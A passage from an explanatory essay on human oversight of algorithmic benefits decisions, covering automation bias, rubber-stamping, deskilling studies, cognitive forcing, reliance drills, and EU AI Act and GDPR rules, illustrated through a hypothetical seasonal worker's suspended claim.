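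Parliaments and courts can examine benefits law for claimants only if they can find out what happened. The Dutch parliament received incomplete documents about a model that was already out of use, and a minister who did not know all the uses of the model's scores could not have explained them. This answers the objection that few claimants understood benefits law before there was software, and that they rely on parliaments and courts to examine it for them.

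Most research on human oversight examines whether the professional judges well. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. An organisation also exercises authority well before the final decision, when it represents need as a predicted cost, or risk as a probability. In the fruit picker's case, this happened when the developer chose stopped payments as the outcome to predict.

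Ji also criticises the usual idea of recourse, which is to tell people what they would have to change to get a different result. The agency might tell the fruit picker that one more month of wages would have brought her score below 80. In doing so, it would assume that a gap in wages should count against her, which is what she most needs to dispute. Ji's paper is philosophical and mainly about life-changing choices such as a career, so a benefits claim is a marginal case for its argument. An agency also can't redesign its software for every claimant who objects, but it could ask seasonal workers what a gap in wages usually means before treating one as a warning sign.

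### Human decisions are opaque too

A defender of the software could reply that the tribunal would have been no better off without it. An officer working alone might have suspended the payment because something about the claim seemed odd, and written "insufficient evidence" without knowing what had made her suspicious. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, provided organisations have to keep the data and the objectives behind them. An investigator can change one fact in a case and run the algorithm again, but can't do the same with a person.

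The Dutch case supports this in part. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight scorecards dating from March 2016 to April 2019 and could see that nationality was among the indicators. A caseworker's private prejudice would have left no such evidence. People at the tax authority also discriminated without using the model. Amnesty International describes how a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

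Software makes good records possible, but an organisation has to decide to keep them. When the regulator published its findings, seven years after the model came into use, the benefits service still could not reconstruct individual selections. For the fruit picker's appeal, the tribunal would need a log of the advice and also a record of who set the threshold and why, and what the officer opened before she pressed "accept".

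If the agency keeps those records, decisions made with a logged system could be easier to audit than an unaided officer's. Otherwise, the agency may be worse off than before, because a precise score and a timestamp can make a decision look better documented than it is.

### Signs of judgement and of rubber-stamping

An auditor who wants to know whether officers are judging claims can start with the time they spend on each one. Very short times are strong evidence that they aren't, since nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Long times are much weaker evidence that they are, because an officer may leave a claim open while she does something else. Averages can also mislead. An officer who spends one minute on each of 54 claims and an hour on each of six others averages almost seven minutes a claim. She may have ignored most of the claims, or she may have sensibly saved her time for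 the hard ones.

Which recommendations an officer rejects is a better sign of how carefully she reviews them than how many she rejects, as the bail judges who overrode an algorithm at random showed. Suppose again that the software is wrong about 2 per cent of routine claims and 30 per cent of unusual ones. An officer who rejects 5 per cent of its recommendations in both groups is probably not responding to what makes a claim unusual. If she rejects a much larger share in the unusual group, she may well be reading the files. But prejudice in favour of certain claimants will also produce a pattern, so the auditor has to check whether her rejections were right. And if the agency sets a target for rejections, officers can meet it without reading anything.

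Requests for more evidence can look like judgement when they are only routine. In the Dutch study, caseworkers wrote to ask for information in 871 of the 1,200 files the model had selected. In 407 of those they received no reply or an incomplete one, and they sent a reminder in only 115. A letter asking for documents therefore doesn't prove that a caseworker wanted to know the answer. A question specific to the claim would be better evidence, such as an officer asking the farm when picking would start again.

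Reasons that an officer writes before she sees the advice are the best of these signs, because the advice can't have influenced them. The record must reliably show when she wrote her reasons and when she saw the advice, or she could write the reasons afterwards. Even then, she may know more than the record suggests. If the agency sends her only claims that score above 80, she knows that each one is suspect, even if she can't see the score. She can also use the same stock phrases for every claim or have a chatbot write her reasons.

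Reasons written after the advice are weaker evidence, since an officer can find some justification for almost any recommendation, but details can still make them convincing. If the officer's note on the fruit picker's claim mentions the farm's letter, which the five-line summary left out, she must have looked beyond the summary. If the note mentions only the three months without wages, the auditor can't tell whether she opened the file and found nothing else that mattered to her, or never opened it.

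## How long use weakens awareness and skill

Suppose the fruit picker wins her appeal, and the agency switches off its software for a month while a developer corrects it. The officer must then decide sixty claims on her own. She doesn't know which claimants the software has already queried, or that many of the new claimants are seasonal workers. She also takes much longer than she once did to work out a claimant's average income, and she is less sure of the answer.

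Long use of an AI adviser can cause two problems. The first is low situation awareness, which means not knowing what is happening, what it means or what is likely to happen next. It can set in within one session, and a good briefing may be enough to fix it. The second is loss of skill, which usually takes longer to develop and needs practice to reverse. After an hour on autopilot, a highly skilled pilot may not know that ice is forming on a wing. A pilot who retired ten years ago might spot the ice at once but still land badly. Both problems make people perform worse without the machine, so researchers can easily mistake one for the other.

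### Losing track of the situation

Chapter 6 of the National Academies committee's report gives three reasons why people who work with automation end up out of the loop. People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens, and trusting the system makes them watch less. The system may give them little information about what it is doing. They are also less engaged when watching a task than when doing it, which Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, describes as the difference between passive and active processing.

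Designers can also remove useful information without meaning to. An officer who phones a farm to confirm a date may hear that the harvest is late this year, which will help her with later claims from the area. If software sends the farm a form instead, she gets the date but doesn't hear about the harvest.

Automation is often meant to free people for other work, so they have good reason to look away from it. The committee points out that a clearer display helps only once a person is looking at it.

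How far people lose track depends on the level of automation, meaning how much control the system has over a task. The committee reviewed experiments that varied which parts of a task the automation did, and drew these conclusions about AI:

| What the AI does | Example in the benefits office | What the committee expects |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers and combines information | Sets out a claimant's payslips by month | Most useful, and least likely to leave people out of the loop |
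| Recommends a decision | Shows a score and "suspend" | May help if people can easily understand the basis for the advice, but may also bias them |
| Carries out a person's instructions | Stops the payments an officer has listed | Saves some work, but people may have to monitor it closely |
| Does the whole job | Reads the file, decides and stops the payment | Most likely to leave people out of the loop and to harm them when it is wrong |

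Sharing a task at an intermediate level kept people better informed than full automation did, but generally not well enough to solve the problem.

Some researchers object that such scales treat people and machines as interchangeable and assume a fixed division of work. Kaber and Endsley reply that levels can change over time, and that designers need some way to say what "semi-autonomous" means. For AI advisers, the scale has another weakness because it describes how the software is set up rather than how people use it. The agency's software only recommends decisions, but if the officer accepts every recommendation, she will know roughly as little about her claims as if the software did the whole job.

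### Why reliable automation is hard to take over from

The committee summarizes Bainbridge's ironies of automation as follows. The more advanced the automation, the more crucial people's contribution becomes and the less likely they are to have the skills for it. They lose those skills because automation takes over the routine work that gave them practice. They are left to handle the situations where something has gone wrong, which tend to be the hardest.

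Bainbridge (1983) described how an experienced operator in an industrial plant who changes a setting brings the output quickly and smoothly to the new level, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so years of watching a machine can turn an expert back into something like a beginner. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study of airline pilots that concluded that flight-deck automation erodes their fine motor skills.

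More automation improves results and lightens people's workload while it works, but people come to depend on it and lose track of the situation, so they do worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Christopher Wickens and colleagues found this pattern when they combined 18 studies in 2014. Few of those studies involved real operators doing complex work.

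Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed crews following realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator with varying amounts of automation. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose and they handled failures no worse.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) were defending their own model in their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, but one of their objections is strong. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself fails, whereas in the simulator a plant valve failed while the computerised procedures kept working and could help the crew deal with it. They also object that the researchers should have measured whether operators knew what the readings were, rather than which readings were important. The crews' own ratings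 did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the effect holds in real workplaces.

Endsley's automation conundrum is that the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know critical information and be able to take over. When automation is reliable, people have good reason to pay attention to something else and few failures to learn from.

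Despite the conundrum, better automation can still let fewer errors through. If software makes 100 errors in 1,000 claims and officers catch half of them, 50 get through. If a better version makes ten errors and the officers are so out of practice that they catch only one, nine get through. Claimants are much better off on average. But the agency is less able to cope if the software suddenly fails on hundreds of claims, for example after a change in the law.

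### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

Most of this research predates modern AI advice. The best-known study of skill loss with AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared how often 19 very experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

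| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4 |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4 |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3 |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to a period of AI use, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for people on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

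The fall was also very uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average, which may explain why some doctors' rates fell so far. This would explain the overall fall only if the first three months had been unusually good for the whole group. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

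Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and felt less responsible, when they worked without the AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less with an AI's help. A habit of looking less carefully could form in weeks and perhaps disappear as quickly.

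A Norwegian trial gives some support to this. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

| Polyp found (per cent) | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
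|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect among Polish doctors may be temporary, because when researchers measured their unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, it is statistically compatible with a fall of about five points. They also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 months more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. Counting only larger polyps would also miss a decline in finding small ones.

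Other studies are reassuring too. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the result. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six doctors, and those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that AI weakens clinicians' unaided work.

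### After the help stops

Experiments outside medicine show how quickly help can affect unaided work. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton, had about 300 chess players, including 36 titled masters, play full games with and without help from an AI. At certain critical moments in the games with help, the AI either gave players the best move or only flagged the moment as important.

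Players who were told the best move chose better on that move, but then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Players who were told only that the moment mattered improved less on that move, but also played better afterwards. For experts, this signal gave more than 70 per cent of the benefit of being told the best move, but weaker players often needed more help.

The researchers think that being told the move reduced players' effort and left them unprepared for what came next. The best move may also have led to positions that the players would not have reached alone and did not understand. In either case, they no longer understood the current game well, but they had not lost their skill at chess. Both kinds of help were still better than none.

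*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with fractions. People solved about a dozen problems, some of them with a chatbot that the researchers then removed without warning. On the next three problems, those who had used the chatbot got 57 per cent right, compared with 73 per cent for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the first part, which removed weak participants mainly from the group without a chatbot. When they repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, the gap was smaller, with chatbot users getting 71 per cent right and the others 77 per cent. Chatbot users had also skipped more problems in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the repeat.

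In the repeat, people who said they had asked mainly for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had the chatbot. People chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with.

### Skills that people never build

Longer studies mostly concern learners. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes an experiment in which more than 200 members of chess clubs trained for three months. Everyone received automatic tips at important moments, and half could also ask for help at any time, including the best move. Those who could ask for help improved by 30 per cent, and the others by 64 per cent. The gap remained weeks after the training ended. Because everyone had some AI help, the experiment doesn't show whether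 either group would have learned more without any.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the same problem in ordinary mathematics courses. Using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online learning platform, they compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which students have to work on inside the platform. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent among college students and 31.3 per cent among high-school students, relative to graph problems. It didn't change detectably among ten-year-olds. In a separate placement test, college students also became faster at word problems, but only when nobody supervised them.

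The researchers then examined 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. The odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A student who would once have had a 60 per cent chance of being right would now have about a 53 per cent chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 44 per cent. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent, presumably because students were using AI to answer.

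Rismanchian and colleagues could not see who had used a chatbot, and the study times and test answers came from separate sets of records. Still, it is hard to think of another change that would make students worse at word problems when supervised and much better at them when unsupervised. An earlier experiment that they cite found a similar pattern among about 1,000 students who practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 48 per cent higher in practice but 17 per cent lower on a later unaided exam.

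AI doesn't always harm learning, however. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and 5.1 points higher a week later. They spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up. Those who mainly had the AI explain things kept their test gains, while those who had it write for them produced somewhat better essays at first but lost that advantage when they had to write alone.

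Results from workplaces are also mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite one study in which customer-support staff learned from an AI assistant, and another in which software engineers who used one while learning new tools did worse on a later test. An officer could learn much more from software that explained the rules on seasonal income than from software that only gave a score of 82.

The greater danger for an agency may be that recruits who have had the software since their first day never learn to judge a claim without it. An officer with ten years' experience who loses this skill could probably recover much of it with practice.

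### How weaker judgement makes deference look sensible

An officer who is out of practice has less reason to check the software's advice, because her checks catch fewer errors. In the earlier example of software that was wrong 6 per cent of the time, a £20 check that caught half of the errors prevented £30 of harm on average. If, after a year of accepting advice, her checks catch only three errors in ten, each prevents £18 of harm on average, which is less than it costs. So she checks less often and gets even less practice.

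The agency could draw the wrong conclusion from this. Suppose its officers were right about 80 per cent of claims when they worked alone, and the software about 90 per cent. If the officers slip to 70 per cent, the software's lead doubles even though the software has not improved. A manager who saw only the latest figures would have a stronger case for telling officers to follow the software.

Something like this may have happened in Poland. After doctors there started using AI, they found adenomas slightly more often with it than without it. The AI seemed to help, though the difference could be due to chance. But the same doctors had found adenomas even more often before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI in the same way, by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

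Nobody seems to have tested the whole loop, in which weaker judgement leads to more deference and deference weakens judgement further. The evidence from the chess clubs comes closest. Students who could ask for help rarely did so at first, but by the end of the three months they were asking for the best move every three or four moves. One of them said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Even strong players asked too often. But the students may have formed a habit without feeling any less able to find a move themselves.

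The loop can also stop. Officers who hear about successful appeals may start checking again, and the inexperienced Norwegian doctors showed no sign of becoming more dependent. Where the loop does take hold, deferring to the software may be the best choice for an officer whose judgement has weakened, but that doesn't show that the agency was right to let it weaken.

### Which skills people can afford to lose

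Some skills are not worth keeping. Few people can find a square root by hand, and it hardly matters, because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong. If the agency's software always calculates overpayments correctly, and a second program can take over when the first breaks down, the officer loses little by becoming slow at the arithmetic. Practising it would leave her less time for claimants.

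This argument applies to carrying out a task that a dependable tool can do, but not to noticing when the tool has gone wrong. Someone who types 4,000 into a calculator instead of 400 needs a rough idea of the answer to catch the mistake. Bainbridge makes a similar distinction about industrial plants, where an operator needs manual skill to take over the process but cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. The officer can forget how to calculate an average income, but she still has to recognise that three months without wages may be normal for a fruit picker.

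The argument also doesn't cover choices with no single right answer, such as whether to give a claimant two more weeks to find a document. A calculator is dependable because everyone agrees on the right answer, and software can't be dependable in that sense when it advises on how much patience a claimant deserves. An officer who has stopped thinking about such questions may also find it hard to explain her decision to the claimant.

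The agency also needs people who can tell whether the software is still dependable. Testing it on seasonal workers' claims requires someone who can work out the right decisions without its help. If every officer who could do that has retired or lost the ability, the agency can only compare the software's answers with those of people who learned the job from it.

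## Ways to keep people deciding

An agency can keep its officers in practice by having them decide some claims before they see the software's score. This also gives the agency a second opinion on those claims.

Other remedies apply at different points in a decision. Payment and feedback gave people in Shaw and Nave's experiment more reason to check, and a good explanation can make checking easier. A display showed helicopter pilots safe turning points but left them to choose their own route, and chess players played better after an AI flagged an important moment without naming a move. None of these remedies prevents an officer from reading the score before she opens the file.

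### Making people think first

Researchers call designs that make people think at the moment of decision "cognitive forcing". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an influential early test in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice, identifying the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

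Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Each of the others faced one of three kinds of forcing: they had to answer first and could then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button if they wanted to see it.

| Choosing which ingredient to remove (per cent) | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64 | 48 |
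| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Chose correctly across all questions | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Forcing made people much better at resisting wrong advice, although they still did worse than people who had no AI on the questions the AI got wrong. It did not make them more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. People must have rejected more good advice or, if they had to press a button to see it, sometimes not pressed the button.

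People also rated the systems with forcing as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On the whole decision, including the choice of a replacement, forcing clearly improved how people handled wrong advice only if they enjoyed effortful thought. It may therefore be least useful to people who don't enjoy such thought, even though they need it most.

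The experiment found no significant difference between the three kinds of forcing, so it does not show that answering first works better than a short wait. A 30-second wait on each of sixty claims would add half an hour to the officer's day. If she needed ten minutes to reach her own view of each claim, answering first on all sixty would take ten hours.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises an experiment on psychiatric decisions about violence risk with 373 participants. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among those who enjoy effortful thought less.

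Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on the kind of work people now give to chatbots. They had 214 participants review an AI's plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan. Others had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step changed, and the rest did both exercises or neither.

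People who looked for assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that exercise. They overlooked significantly fewer errors than people who did the what-if exercise, but not significantly fewer than people who did no exercise. When the researchers allowed for differences between participants and tasks, people who looked for assumptions seemed to give less accurate feedback than people who did no exercise. Because these results conflict, the experiment only weakly supports either exercise. Participants rated the combination of both as the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance either.

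Mitchell and colleagues point out that having people judge first leaves a record for later audit. This is useful even if people's decisions are no more accurate than before.

### Withholding doubtful advice

Software can also decline to give advice when its advice is likely to be wrong. This should help when an officer would otherwise accept an answer just because one is available. Developers often assume that people who get no advice will decide as they would without the AI.

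Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. The clinicians read about hospital patients struggling to breathe and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. They did three cases alone and six with an AI that estimated how likely each illness was. For half of the clinicians, the AI withheld its wrong estimates and displayed a message that it deferred to them. The figures below cover only the illnesses the AI misjudged, plus a few it judged correctly but whose estimates the researchers withheld to make the system less perfect.

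| Treatment decisions (per cent) | No AI | Wrong estimates shown | Wrong estimates withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62 | 50 | 55 |
| Treated an illness the patient did not have | 40 | 55 | 41 |
| Failed to treat an illness the patient had | 31 | 41 | 42 |

Withholding the estimates removed nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment but didn't reduce the extra missed treatment, which Jabbour and colleagues consider potentially the more harmful error for these patients. Some clinicians may have taken the lack of an estimate as a sign that the patient didn't have the illness, although each had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The illnesses the AI did mention may also have come to mind more easily.

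Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but by only 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help. However, the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which estimates the system would withhold. A real system doesn't have the right answers, so it has to estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Software trained without data on seasonal workers may assign high confidence to the fruit picker's score of 82, and would then show it as usual.

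When an AI sometimes withholds advice, people may also respond differently to the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Everyone answered first, then saw an AI's response and could change their answer. The AI always gave advice to one group, but gave the other none on two randomly chosen decisions. The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups got advice.

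Among the 30 per cent who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance of advice was 53.3 per cent in the group whose AI had sometimes withheld it and 38.2 per cent in the group that had always received it. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1 and 73.4 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The self-rated experts seem to have grown tired of constant advice. Over the session, those who always received it became less willing to accept it on questions they had got wrong, while those whose AI sometimes withheld it did not.

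Wolczynski and colleagues think the AI's occasional silence spared the experts some of the work of comparing its view with their own. The experts did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only about 2 points of the 15-point difference, so most of it may have another cause.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the results concern underreliance and don't show whether people would follow bad advice. An officer who thinks of herself as an expert might listen more to software that sometimes gives no score, which would be an improvement if the remaining scores were good.

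### Planting mistakes

An agency could give its officers some bad advice on purpose to test more directly whether they judge the advice they get. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, call this a reliance drill and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff.

In the main example, doctors use an AI to draft replies to patients. In about one draft in a thousand, the AI deliberately inserts a small but important medical error. If a doctor tries to send that draft, the system blocks it and tells her about the error. A doctor who keeps missing errors might take a course. If many doctors keep missing them, the hospital might redesign the work or stop using the AI.

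The organisation has to choose the planted mistakes carefully. Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. If an officer accepts an error that would have fooled her without the software too, the drill has revealed a gap in her knowledge, not overreliance. The organisation also has to make sure that drills can't hurt anyone. Where a false output would always be too dangerous, as in the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a training environment. A benefits agency could use closed files with the names changed, so that the drill doesn't delay any claimant's rent money.

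They also list several side effects. Staff may become anxious if they expect to be tricked, or may start rejecting good advice. Some may switch to an AI that their employer doesn't monitor. Mitchell and colleagues, who suggest planting errors in the work of AI agents, add that records of who missed what are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse them to rate staff. The researchers would use a missed error as a sign that someone needs a break, a different task or more training.

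Hunter and colleagues report no test of their proposal, but they suggest a trial in which medical students answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two drills. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, 13.6 per cent of testers refused a planted dangerous command, which shows that planted errors can reveal poor checking. The study did not test whether people check better after learning they missed one.

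An agency can use the rule for when checking is worthwhile to estimate roughly how often it would need to run drills. In the earlier example, the software was wrong about 3.4 per cent of claims, and an officer had reason to check every claim only if the figure was above 4 per cent. Planting one error per thousand claims would raise it to about 3.5 per cent, still too low to change her behaviour. Planting ten would raise it to about 4.4 per cent, which would make checking worth her while, provided she minded missing a planted error as much as a real one. But catching planted errors doesn't protect any claimants, so she would still be spending £20,000 of her time on a thousand claims to prevent £17,000 of real losses.

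Rare drills are therefore better suited to measuring overreliance than to preventing it, and they only test whether people catch the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant. A manager who doesn't know that seasonal workers have gaps in their wages won't plant an error involving those gaps.

### What Article 14 requires

Lawmakers have mostly tried to keep people deciding by requiring a human overseer. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

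Article 14 also names automation bias. Overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the system's output, especially when the system makes recommendations. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not yet apply to benefits software. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

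People can be aware of a bias and still not resist it. A supplier could add a warning about automation bias to its training slides and put an "override" button next to "accept", and the officer could still accept every recommendation. As with the general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, she would not know which recommendation to doubt. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a regulator could object to a system whose overseers never catch anything. But the Act does not set a minimum share of errors that they must catch.

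The EU AI Act sets a stricter oversight rule for systems that identify people remotely by their face or another physical trait. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This is closer to two independent checks, although both people start from the match the system proposed.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society recommends testing safety-critical AI with representative users in realistic conditions before anyone relies on it. The tests would have to show that operators can detect the system's failures and take over in time, even when they are inattentive or busy with something else. A benefits agency that adopted this standard would test its officers on a full day's queue. The tests would be expensive, and the agency would have to repeat them as the software and staff changed, but they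 would show whether officers catch the system's errors in time, which the presence of an override button doesn't establish.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if it is necessary for a contract with them, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it.

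Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot get around the word "solely" by having someone press "accept" as a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The company argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse consumer loans when the score is too low.

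The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA could explain the score but would not have to, because it had not made the decision.

This ruling matters for decision opacity because the Court focused on the step that largely determined the outcome rather than on the last person in the chain. If an agency's officers suspend nearly every claim that scores above 80, a claimant could argue that the score was the decision, even if the log shows an officer's number. That would extend the ruling, which concerned two companies and a loan, to a single public body. The Court also did not say how heavily someone must rely on a score before it counts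 as the decision. A high acceptance rate would not prove heavy reliance, since officers who read every file would also agree with good software most of the time.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful".

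Green argues that people cannot do what the policies expect, because they don't reliably notice an algorithm's mistakes and often make things worse when they override it. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. A government that would struggle to defend an unreliable risk score can say that an official makes the final decision, adopt the score without fixing it, and blame the official if something goes wrong.

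Green would replace human oversight with a requirement that institutions justify their use of an algorithm. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it as the agency proposes. The agency could then use the algorithm only if the public or its representatives reviewed and approved this justification. The manager who set the threshold at 80 to suit the number of investigators would have had to defend that choice before any claimant lost a payment.

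The experiments on nurses, radiologists and pilots support much of Green's first argument, as does the finding that most of the bail judges overrode an algorithm at random. But a tenth of the judges did better than the algorithm, and people's performance varies a lot with the task and with how they receive the advice. It is therefore more accurate to say that an agency shouldn't assume its officers can oversee the software than that they can't. Green's demand for evidence fits this more cautious claim equally well.

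His alternative has weaknesses too. Reviewers who approve software in January may not foresee that seasonal workers will start to apply in June. They also depend on what the agency tells them, and the Dutch parliament could not get a complete set of documents even after a scandal. If nobody had to look at individual claims, the agency might learn of mistakes in the software only from claimants who appealed.

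There are other reasons to keep people responsible for deciding. The fruit picker can explain her letter from the farm to an officer, who can decide to wait for more evidence even if no one designed the software to allow for that. Some decisions, such as whether to allow two more weeks for a document, have no right answer, so no one could prove the software accurate on them. And a person who loses her housing support may reasonably want someone to have considered her case, however good the agency's statistics are.

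All of this is compatible with Green's central point. He objects to treating officials' involvement as a safeguard without evidence that it works, not to officials making decisions. An agency could keep requiring officials to decide, for the claimant's sake, but it would still have to prove by other means that its software is safe to use.

### Slowing everyone down or reserving some decisions

Officers need time to meet a duty to decide, and their agency has to choose how they use it. An officer with sixty claims and an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If the agency adds the same wait or compulsory question to every claim, she thinks a little more about each one but may not have time to phone a farm about any of them. She may also start answering the question automatically, as people approving requests from coding agents seem to have done.

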